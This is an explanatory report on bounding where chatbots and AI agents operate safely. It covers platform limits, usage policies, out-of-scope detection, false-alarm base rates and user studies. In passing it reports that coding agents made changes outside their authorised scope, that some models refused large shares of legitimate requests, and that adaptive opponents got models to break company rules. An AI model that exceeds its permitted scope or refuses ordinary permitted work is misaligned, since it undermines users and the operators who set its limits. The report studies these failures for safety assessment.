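### Platforms without a fixed domain

Many companies now give their staff a platform for building agents, and the four-part boundary is hard to apply to these platforms. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on another. The draft describes the ODD of such a platform as "open by construction", because the tools vary by session and agents come and go. One Profile for the whole platform "would be too broad to bind anything".

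The remedy is a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits for every session without defining the session's purpose. No agent may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a gate. The software must make action classes outside a stated set unavailable, not just prohibited, and no session may access data it isn't authorised to use. The platform also keeps a permanent record of the limits that applied to each session so auditors can check them later.

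A single session that exceeds the ceiling falsifies the platform's claim. Each hosted agent still has its own Profile, but it refers to the platform's, so if the platform's claim becomes void, every agent's Profile does too. Hsu and colleagues list this dependence on a single claim among the limitations of their scheme. They also say that the ceiling concerns only containment and is not evidence that an agent does good work.

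The remedy in effect replaces a missing limit on the domain with a limit on actions. This works well for payments, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot send money, whatever anyone types. It does much less to prevent harmful advice, because a chatbot needs no tools or access to data to tell a child to use any bowl in the microwave, and almost any limit on actions would still allow it to do so.

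### The operational envelope and the three layers

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose an Agent Operational Envelope that similarly specifies permitted actions, subject areas, rules that must always hold, legal constraints and a level of autonomy. An agent complies if every step it takes satisfies all the applicable limits. In their example, a compliance analyst agent may file reports of suspicious activity but may not approve loans, and it must never tell customers about such a report.

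That agent is allowed to file the report itself and escalates when it is uncertain. The alert-sorting agent in Hsu and colleagues' draft is not allowed to file one. Both documents are clear, and an auditor could check either, but neither format determines whether a person should make the decision.

Tuan and Sanyal derive both the envelope and its tests from a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules. In a pilot with 125 regulatory requirements, these tests covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around user personas. They also covered more than tests produced by simply prompting a language model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About half of the requirements had no test even under the formal-description method, which used the most information.

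They also report a case at a Vietnamese bank, where a screening agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list during a trial because a faulty setting had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An envelope that lists "sanctions" as a subject area would not reveal this fault, because it has no entry for spelling. The take-off domain similarly omitted temperature.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing checks into layers according to when each can take place. In its example, a care-home robot is told to visit three rooms and bring water if residents need it. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intention and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. An operational layer then checks whether current conditions lie inside the ODD, and blocks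 the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves.

Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities *p*(user), *p*(operational) and *p*(functional), then

P(all three hold) ≥ *p*(user) + *p*(operational) + *p*(functional) − 2

With 99% for each layer, the bound is 97%. The bound holds even if the layers' failures are not independent, which is useful if the same language model serves several layers.

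The chain starts from the assumption that the person making the request has the authority to make it. This concerns the person's role, not the quality of the instruction, so an authorised caregiver who names the wrong room still satisfies it. If the assumption is false, an ordinary contract of this kind guarantees nothing.

Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions depart from those assumed, which requires a way to measure the departure. For rainfall this is simple, since 12 mm an hour is 2 mm over a 10 mm limit. But there is no accepted measure of how far one chatbot request is from another, and two messages that differ only by the word "not" may need opposite responses.

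### Limits on the agent and limits on people

Limits on an agent are usually easier to enforce than limits on its users. An operator can remove an agent's access to a payment system, but not a user's ability to lie, lend somebody a password or act on bad advice. Limits on the agent also restrict what people can do through it.

Current products rely heavily on such limits, although users often set them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users configure the agent's scope, such as which folders it may read. Fifteen asked for approval while running, and 14 accepted written rules.

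These mechanisms differ in strength. Ordinary software can check every file access against a list of permitted folders. A rule in plain English usually depends on the agent's language model to interpret and follow it. Wang and colleagues compare this to "asking the agent to promise to behave". Approval depends on the user's attention, and a single coding task can produce dozens of requests. Users who tire of them may click "always allow", which widens the agent's scope. None of the 21 systems has a principled way of narrowing it again.

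### Usage policies and age limits

Usage policies are the most common written limits on users. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Both apply to ordinary users and to businesses that build products on the companies' models. The table separates terms that software helps to enforce from those that depend mainly on the customer.

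| Term | Whom it binds | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI: no help with weapons or malicious hacking | All users | Both companies monitor use and can withdraw access; Anthropic also blocks some outputs in real time |
| Anthropic: a qualified person reviews individual medical advice before the patient gets it | Whoever uses the model to provide the advice | The customer must arrange the review |
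| OpenAI: a licensed professional takes part when a tool gives others tailored advice that requires a licence | Whoever builds or offers the tool | The customer must arrange it |
| Anthropic: public-facing chatbots disclose that they are AI | The business that runs the chatbot | The customer must add the notice |
| Anthropic: equipment that could injure people has limits on quantities such as speed, force or dose | Whoever connects the model to the equipment | The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce the limits |

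The last term is the closest to an engineering ODD. A drug pump with a fixed maximum dose will not exceed it, even if the model's command is for ten times as much. Anthropic requires the customer to build this barrier.

Even where a developer uses software to enforce boundaries, the written and enforced boundaries differ. Anthropic notes that a blocked output does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy. It also offers adjusted safeguards to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity, so two people who send the same request may get different results. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, people who use the service also "represent and warrant" that their inputs and the actions they direct will not break its rules or the law (Anthropic). This legal promise, like a rule in a car's manual, is weak evidence of what people will do.

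OpenAI writes in its policy that "We assume the very best of our users", and in the next paragraph that it monitors and enforces the rules. The first statement is a courtesy that a safety case could not use as a behavioural assumption. According to OpenAI's list of changes, developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring scales better, but OpenAI no longer receives a statement of each product's purpose before the product launches.

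Age limits are meant to restrict who uses a product. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* limits the company's consumer product to people over 18, who must confirm their age when they open an account. If the company's systems detect signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until the user passes an age check, for example with a selfie or an identity document. In certain US states, the mobile app also uses age information from app stores to block minors (Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*). Businesses can still offer minors products built on Claude under additional rules, so the age limit applies to the consumer product rather than to the model.

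OpenAI includes teenagers in ChatGPT's domain but changes how the system treats them. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age and the times of day when the user is active. If the model estimates that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as violent role play and depictions of self-harm. It applies the same restrictions when the user's age is uncertain, and adults can restore full access with a selfie.

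OpenAI gives no error rates in that announcement, but a hypothetical example shows why they matter. Suppose 5% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would find 45,000 minors, miss 5,000 and flag 47,500 adults. Even with a good detector, a claim that all users are adults would be false, so a developer would still need evidence on what happens to the 5,000 minors it missed.

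### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a legal ODD. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation all help define this purpose. The purpose helps determine whether the system is high-risk and therefore subject to additional duties.

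A provider can say what a product is for, but the Act does not let it assume that people will use the product only for that purpose. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, even includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

General-purpose products fit this scheme badly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. Enzai, a compliance firm, quotes a passage under which "merely asserting" an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If a provider presents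 a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. The law firm Freshfields concludes that providers should describe the intended use across all their materials.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), users of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT may also take on a provider's obligations if they choose a high-risk use for it. An employer who used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for it as a provider, even if the chatbot behaved exactly as before.

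The Commission's attention to marketing also makes sense for safety. If a pharmacy limits its chatbot to refills in a technical document but invites patients in its advertising to ask anything about medicines, they will ask about doses. The advertising helps to cause the misuse. NHTSA suspected that the name "Autopilot" had a similar effect.

### A specimen domain for a refill bot

Here is a domain for an invented pharmacy chatbot that takes orders for repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist checks every order before anyone dispenses the medicine.

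| Entry | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Can software measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A logged-in patient aged 18 or over | No account, or a child's account | Yes, from the pharmacy's records |
| Person typing | The patient or a registered carer | Anyone else with the password | No |
| Requests | Refills; order status; collection times | Doses; symptoms; side effects; everything else | Partly, with a classifier that makes mistakes |
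| Medicines | Valid repeat prescriptions due within seven days | Controlled drugs; expired prescriptions; early refills | Yes, from the prescription record |
| Language | English; Spanish | All other languages | Partly; short messages are hard to identify |
| Conversation length | Up to 12 messages from the patient | A 13th message | Yes, by counting |
| Bot's actions | Read the prescription record; send an order to the pharmacist | Change a drug, dose or delivery address | Yes, from its access rights |
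| Patient's health | No relevant change since the last supply | Pregnancy; a new illness; medicine from elsewhere | No; the bot can only ask |
| Use of the medicine | The patient follows the label | Sharing; stockpiling; doubling a missed dose | No |

The pharmacy limits conversations to 12 messages because it has tested them only up to that length. Software can enforce this limit perfectly, but counting messages can't show whether a conversation has moved beyond refills. How well software can recognise an out-of-scope request is a separate problem.

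The exit response needs as much care as the limits. A bot that only refuses could leave someone with epilepsy without medicine over a weekend. For an ordinary exit, the bot therefore sends the conversation to a pharmacist and tells the patient when to expect an answer. When the pharmacy is closed, it gives the number of an out-of-hours service. If a message mentions an overdose or another emergency, the bot tells the patient to call the emergency services at once and alerts the staff. If the conversation reaches its limit halfway through an order, the bot cancels the order, tells the patient, and passes the request on.

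The developers' policies fit this design fairly well. Anthropic exempts from its human review requirement systems that carry out a decision a person has already made, or that apply a fixed rule without judging the individual. This exemption would normally cover a refill on an existing prescription, but not an answer to "Can I take two tonight?", which is advice on a dose. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, and the pharmacist's check would provide that review.

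Four of the nine entries come directly from records, counts or access rights. In an Agent Reliability Profile, a named owner's statement would be the only possible evidence for the three entries that software cannot measure, unless the pharmacy collected evidence about its patients. How much this matters depends on what could go wrong if one of these entries were false.

Someone else who uses a patient's password can order only a medicine that is already due, for delivery to the address on file. The intruder may learn what the patient takes, which is a breach of privacy, but cannot easily obtain the drug. The safety argument therefore relies mostly on the limits on the bot's actions and very little on who is typing.

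The bot may miss changes in the patient's health, which is a more serious gap. It can ask whether anything has changed, but some people will say no without thinking. Suppose pharmacists telephone 400 randomly chosen patients who answered no, and find eight had a change that mattered. The rate of false answers is then probably between 1% and 4%. If the bot handles 50,000 refills a month, roughly 500 to 2,000 would be based on a false answer. The pharmacy could ask about specific changes, such as pregnancy, or require a call from a pharmacist for the riskiest medicines.

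Nobody can monitor whether patients follow the label, just as nobody could when they ordered by telephone. The pharmacy can reasonably compare the bot with the telephone service instead of assuming that patients always follow the label. It would need to find out whether the bot is worse, for instance because a pharmacist on the telephone used to notice when a patient sounded confused.

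## Recognising when a conversation has left the domain

The pharmacy's refill bot can check a prescription date against its records, but deciding whether a patient's question is still about a refill takes judgement. Software has to make that judgement from the text, usually within a second or two. It will miss some out-of-scope requests and flag some that are in scope. When out-of-scope requests are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is quite accurate.

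### From coin flips to open requests

A few language tasks have a boundary as clear as a rainfall limit. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a guide from Fraunhofer. A language model reads about somebody flipping a coin and works out which side is up. The ODD allows at most two flips, so a text with three is outside it. If the texts use a standard phrase for each flip, a few lines of code can count the flips.

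The guide's other example is a cake recipe sent to a chatbot that troubleshoots internet connections. Anyone can tell that the recipe is out of scope, although there is nothing to count. A customer's question about whether to cool an overheating router in the fridge is harder to classify, because it concerns both the connection and electrical safety. A foundation model is a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Mock and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to describe the possible inputs of such a model the way carmakers describe a driving domain, and recommend defining a domain for each application instead.

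Even for one application, there is no agreed scale for measuring language, as there is for measuring rain in millimetres. The meaning of a message also depends on what came before. "Two, please" is in scope if the refill bot has just asked how many repeat items to order, but it means nothing by itself.

People can make the same request for different reasons. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, one professional imagined somebody seeking methamphetamine because a landlord would accept it instead of rent. A clinician would ask what the person needed. Users in the study described refusals based on a misreading of their intentions, and wanted a chance to explain before the chatbot refused.

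### Four ways to detect an out-of-scope input

| Method | What it takes in | What it outputs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier with a reject option | The message | One of a fixed list of requests, or "out of scope" | Assigns an unfamiliar request to the nearest listed one |
| Distance in embedding space | The message, and the chatbot's instructions or sample messages | A similarity score | Confuses similar wording with similar purpose |
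| Topic guardrail | The chatbot's instructions and the message | A probability that the message is off-topic | Meets messages unlike its training examples; has little to go on if the instructions are broad |
| The chatbot's own model | The instructions and the conversation so far | An answer or a refusal | Answers anyway |

An intent classifier scores a message against each kind of request on its list. It can reject a message when even the best score is low, or learn "out of scope" as an extra label. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested several classifiers on a public dataset with 150 kinds of request and 1,000 messages that fit none of them. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on labelled examples, caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only the list of requests, caught 85.6%. Rodrigues and Vas therefore favour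 the larger model where out-of-scope messages matter for safety.

Their figures also imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope messages (3.5%), while RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11 (0.2%). Haiku typically took a second to respond and RoBERTa about two milliseconds. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) combines the two approaches by sending a message to a large model only when the classifier is uncertain. This saves time and money, but the large model can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes because it never receives those messages.

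An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings usually have similar lists. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared the use of embeddings with other methods for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Flagging messages whose similarity to the chatbot's instructions fell below a simple cut-off caught only 42% of off-topic messages. A stricter cut-off would have caught more, but also raised more false alarms. For the refill bot, "Is my blood pressure tablet due?" is in scope and "Is my blood pressure tablet too strong?" is not, though the two questions share most of their words.

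Chua and colleagues then trained a topic guardrail on pairs of instructions and messages. It caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. However, GPT-4o had written both the training and the test messages. The guardrail caught 74% of a separate set of harmful requests, which were off-topic for the specialised chatbots in the test. The agency has used off-topic guardrails internally since September 2024, typically with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning when the instructions are as broad as "Chat about anything", which comes close to describing a general-purpose chatbot.

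### How well assistants keep to a fixed purpose

The simplest method is to tell the chatbot what its job is and rely on it to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 assistants for jobs such as banking help and medical scheduling. Each assistant's instructions listed what it could and could not do and gave a standard reply for out-of-scope requests. The researchers asked each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 unrelated exam questions. They also had a language model rewrite the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the answer. The table gives some of the results for English.

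| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain exam questions refused | Disguised exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The refusal columns can mislead when read without the first column. GPT-4o mini looks strict, but it also turned away more than a third of the people it was supposed to help. Two of the leading models of 2025 did well on all three measures. Both now have successors, so the table is better evidence of how much models differ than of what current models can do.

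Once a model had accepted one question it should have refused, it often accepted more. Lei and colleagues tested this with a human resources assistant by starting the conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously accepted. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain exam questions then fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral (24B) still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

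With a reminder after each message to follow the original instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of proper questions. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 56.6% of proper questions, down from 96.7%. Operators therefore have to test such a remedy on the model they will use.

A detector's average error rate is not an upper limit on how often deliberate attackers succeed, because they choose inputs to defeat it. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) found that six models broke company rules in under 4% of single requests, but an adaptive opponent got them to break between 25% and 84% of the rules.

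### Requests just outside the boundary

Ordinary users are more likely to ask for something slightly different from what the designers expected than for something far outside the domain, such as an exam answer from a banking assistant. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested such near misses with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer and 1,676 generated conversations. In each conversation, a machine operator describes a fault and an AI adviser names the next step. In half of them, the operator also mentions something the flowchart does not cover, and the adviser should then say so, ask a question or refer the problem to someone else.

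The ten models correctly recognised that a conversation had left the domain between 27.4% and 81.3% of the time. They recognised up to 98.5% of questions that had nothing to do with the repair, but did much worse when the operator reported a symptom missing from the flowchart. The most common mistake was to name a real step that did not apply, which happened in 15.7% to 67.4% of the out-of-scope turns. The models invented a step in at most 8.6% of them. A guardrail that only checks whether the advice comes from the manual would miss the more common mistake, and an operator might trust the wrong step because it is in the manual.

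After a mistake, the models gave the correct next step at most 9.1% of the time, compared with at least 70.1% in ordinary conversations. The study did not test the leading models of 2026, and its conversations were synthetic. The prompt also contained other instructions besides the one to abstain. When abstaining was the only task, the models made fewer errors, but still a substantial number.

Newer models still have trouble with indirect signs. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations about adolescent mental health. A prompt written with teenagers in mind reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but even with it the chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed it in any branch of a scenario, so the failure rate per reply would be lower.

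Coding agents made far fewer unauthorised changes when the request stated the limits of the task. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three products each attempted 128 tasks. With the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks ended with changes outside the authorised scope. After the researchers added a statement of scope, none did. For a single product, 128 tasks without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. A user can often express the scope of a coding task as files and permitted changes, so checking whether an agent exceeded it is much more clear-cut than judging whether a teenager's remark hints at suicide.

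### Leaving the domain in small steps

A detector has to compare the whole conversation with the written domain. Suppose a patient asks the refill bot whether a prescription is ready, then whether the tablets are the same strength as last time, then whether a stronger tablet is easy to split, and finally, "Would half be enough?" Each question follows naturally from the one before, but the last is a request for dosing advice. A detector that compares each message only with the previous one could pass all four, and one that reads only the last message would lack the context to interpret "half".

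*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that much safety testing still scores messages one at a time. It proposes keeping a running record of how far the subject has moved, what the user has disclosed and whether the chatbot's refusals have softened. It also measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. As with a car's detection distance, the warning has to come early enough to act on, which here means before the chatbot answers the dose question.

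The chatbot's own behaviour can drift as well. According to *DIAL* (2026), an instruction given once at the start loses influence as the conversation gets longer. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model began to exceed its word limit in the second turn, and a reminder in the fourth corrected this. A word limit is easy to check, so the operator can tell when a reminder is due. A limit on subject matter is harder to check, so the operator might repeat the instructions every few messages, or end the conversation after a fixed number of messages, as the refill bot does.

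OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages" or hidden in ordinary conversation. Its safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise such signs, so far cover only self-harm and harm to others.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is out of scope, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the conversations that are in scope. In a million conversations, 1,000 are out of scope and the detector catches 950. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 others. The share of its alarms that are correct is

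950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

So about ten in every eleven alarms are false. The topic guardrail from Singapore had similar error rates on its own test data, but 99% of its alarms were correct because off-topic messages were common in that data.

| Share of conversations out of scope | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
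| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The refill bot might be in the first row, since patients often have questions about their medicines. Suicide risk on a general chatbot is closer to the third row. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this was 1.2 million of more than 800 million people. If the detector in the example checked each user once a week, it would raise about 1.1 million correct alarms and 8 million false ones, and miss 60,000 people.

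The base rate also affects the choice between Haiku and RoBERTa. If only one message in 1,000 were out of scope, about 2% of Haiku's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% of RoBERTa's. But RoBERTa would still miss 42% of the out-of-scope messages, while Haiku would miss 14%. The better choice depends on whether missed out-of-scope messages or false alarms do more harm, and on how many false alarms the operator can handle.

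Checking every message makes false alarms more common. If each message has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 11% of in-scope conversations with 12 messages would set off at least one. A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged conversations. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but in practice the same misleading phrase may well cause errors in both.

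Measured rates of false alarms vary widely with the questions asked. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of 610 mental health conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, while the other 18 models refused none. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The three other models in that study refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks.

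False-alarm rates also change between versions of a model. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments, Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items and its successor Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, nearly always because the request triggered restrictions on cyber content. An operator who measured false alarms with one version would have to measure them again after an update.

### What a chatbot can do after an alarm

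False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 10,940 alarms in the example, the work would take about 1,800 hours, over 90% of it on conversations that were in scope. A clarifying question takes the user a few seconds and can resolve many of these cases, so it makes sense as a first step when the danger is not immediate. For a possible overdose, the delay could do more harm than a false alarm.

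When a car leaves its domain, it can reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. The closest equivalent for a chatbot seems to be refusal, but refusing can leave people in danger, as in the microwave example and ReGuard's driving task. Refusal works better when the system is taking an action. For example, a refill bot that cancels an unfinished order cannot send the wrong medicine.

Redirection sends the user to a better source of help. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times.

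All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they continued when users refused. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 of the users' refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot in five cases, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

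Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after the user declined a referral, though they rarely repeated the referral. Across all chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Nobody has yet established which response makes real people more likely to seek help, so it is unclear whether persistence is better. Nepal and colleagues also used a fixed script and did not test the consumer apps, which may have extra safeguards. In their study, a test of the first reply alone would have rated all 17 chatbots almost equally.

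A handover to a person is more promising. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) counts both a correct transfer to a human and a correct statement that a request is out of scope as proper endings. This keeps a test from rewarding an agent that carries on when it should stop. The two endings differ for safety, because only the transfer leaves somebody responsible for the user's problem. Giving the user a telephone number does not complete a transfer, since the user might not call or nobody might answer.

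Ending the chat is the most complete way for a conversational AI to stop, and the closest to switching off. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) introduced this option for "persistently harmful or abusive" conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, reports that Claude uses it as a last resort after several attempts at redirection. According to AINews, Claude does not use it when there are signs that someone is at imminent risk.

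None of these responses is a minimal risk condition for every conversation. Stopping a car removes most of the danger because the danger comes largely from its motion. Harm from a conversation often depends on what the user does next, and a chatbot that has gone silent cannot influence that. The nearest equivalent to stopping the car is to hand the user over to a qualified person and keep the chatbot in the conversation until that person accepts. For the refill bot, the pharmacy could measure how many patients reach a pharmacist after an alarm, how long they wait, and what happens to those who give up.

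## How real users depart from the assumed user

The refill chatbot's domain assumes a patient who follows the label and mentions any new illness, and the safety claim applies to that patient. Real users are harder to bound than roads or weather. Much of what matters about them is hidden, such as a symptom they have not mentioned, and even software that interpreted every message correctly would have only what they chose to type. Users also vary widely in what they know, what they want and how they feel, and the chatbot's replies change what they do next.

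Rain is variable too, and a car cannot always measure it, but it does not respond to the car:

P(rain in the next hour | what the car does) = P(rain in the next hour)

The weather does not depend on which car is driving, so engineers can record a year of it with one car and use the record to test the next model. A log of last year's chatbot conversations can't be reused in the same way, because it shows how people behaved when they were getting last year's replies. The same people may write different messages to a new version.

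### What people left out when they asked about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a randomised study that compared language models working alone with people using the same models. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

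The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had agreed beforehand on the right course of action and the relevant conditions for each scenario.

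| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants using the models named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

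The table shows that GPT-4o's success rate fell by 29 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Improving only the model's medical knowledge would address just the 5% of cases it got wrong when given the full scenario.

To explain the first drop, Bean and colleagues examined 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. The sample is small, and nine out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even at 15%, the assumption that users describe all their relevant symptoms would fail far too often for a safety argument to rely on it.

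The second drop came after the model had already mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Both they and the control group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

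Participants used the chatbots in very different ways. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Two seemed to trust the advice partly because they saw the model as human-like. One held back information to test the model's suggestions. In an extreme case, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A domain entry such as "patient reports a severe headache" would cover both messages but would not determine which advice the patient gets.

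A developer can replace an assumption about users with a requirement on the system. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Similarly, a developer could require a chatbot to ask about neck stiffness before it gives any advice on a headache. Engineers can test whether the chatbot asks, but they would still need evidence that people answer accurately and act on the advice.

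The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so the percentages are out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. Their results give reason for doubt, since models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions matched to scenarios where the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients also did better than the human participants and were poor predictors of the participants' results. The participants were not ill, and people frightened by real symptoms might describe them more or less carefully.

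### The users that a typical sample misses

About three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations were everyday requests, such as help with writing or practical advice, according to a September 2025 OpenAI statement cited in the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Health questions are also common. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

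Only a tiny share of conversations show acute distress. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users who express suicidal intent, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment, though the groups may overlap.

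A test with typical users would reveal little about these groups. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users, a developer would expect one or two to express suicidal intent in a given week, and there is a 22% chance that none would. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot responds badly to fewer than 1% of users who express suicidal intent, the developer would need to test it with 299 of these users without a failure, as with Waymo's closed lanes. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 200,000 users. Developers therefore have to search for these conversations deliberately, and their results depend on the search method.

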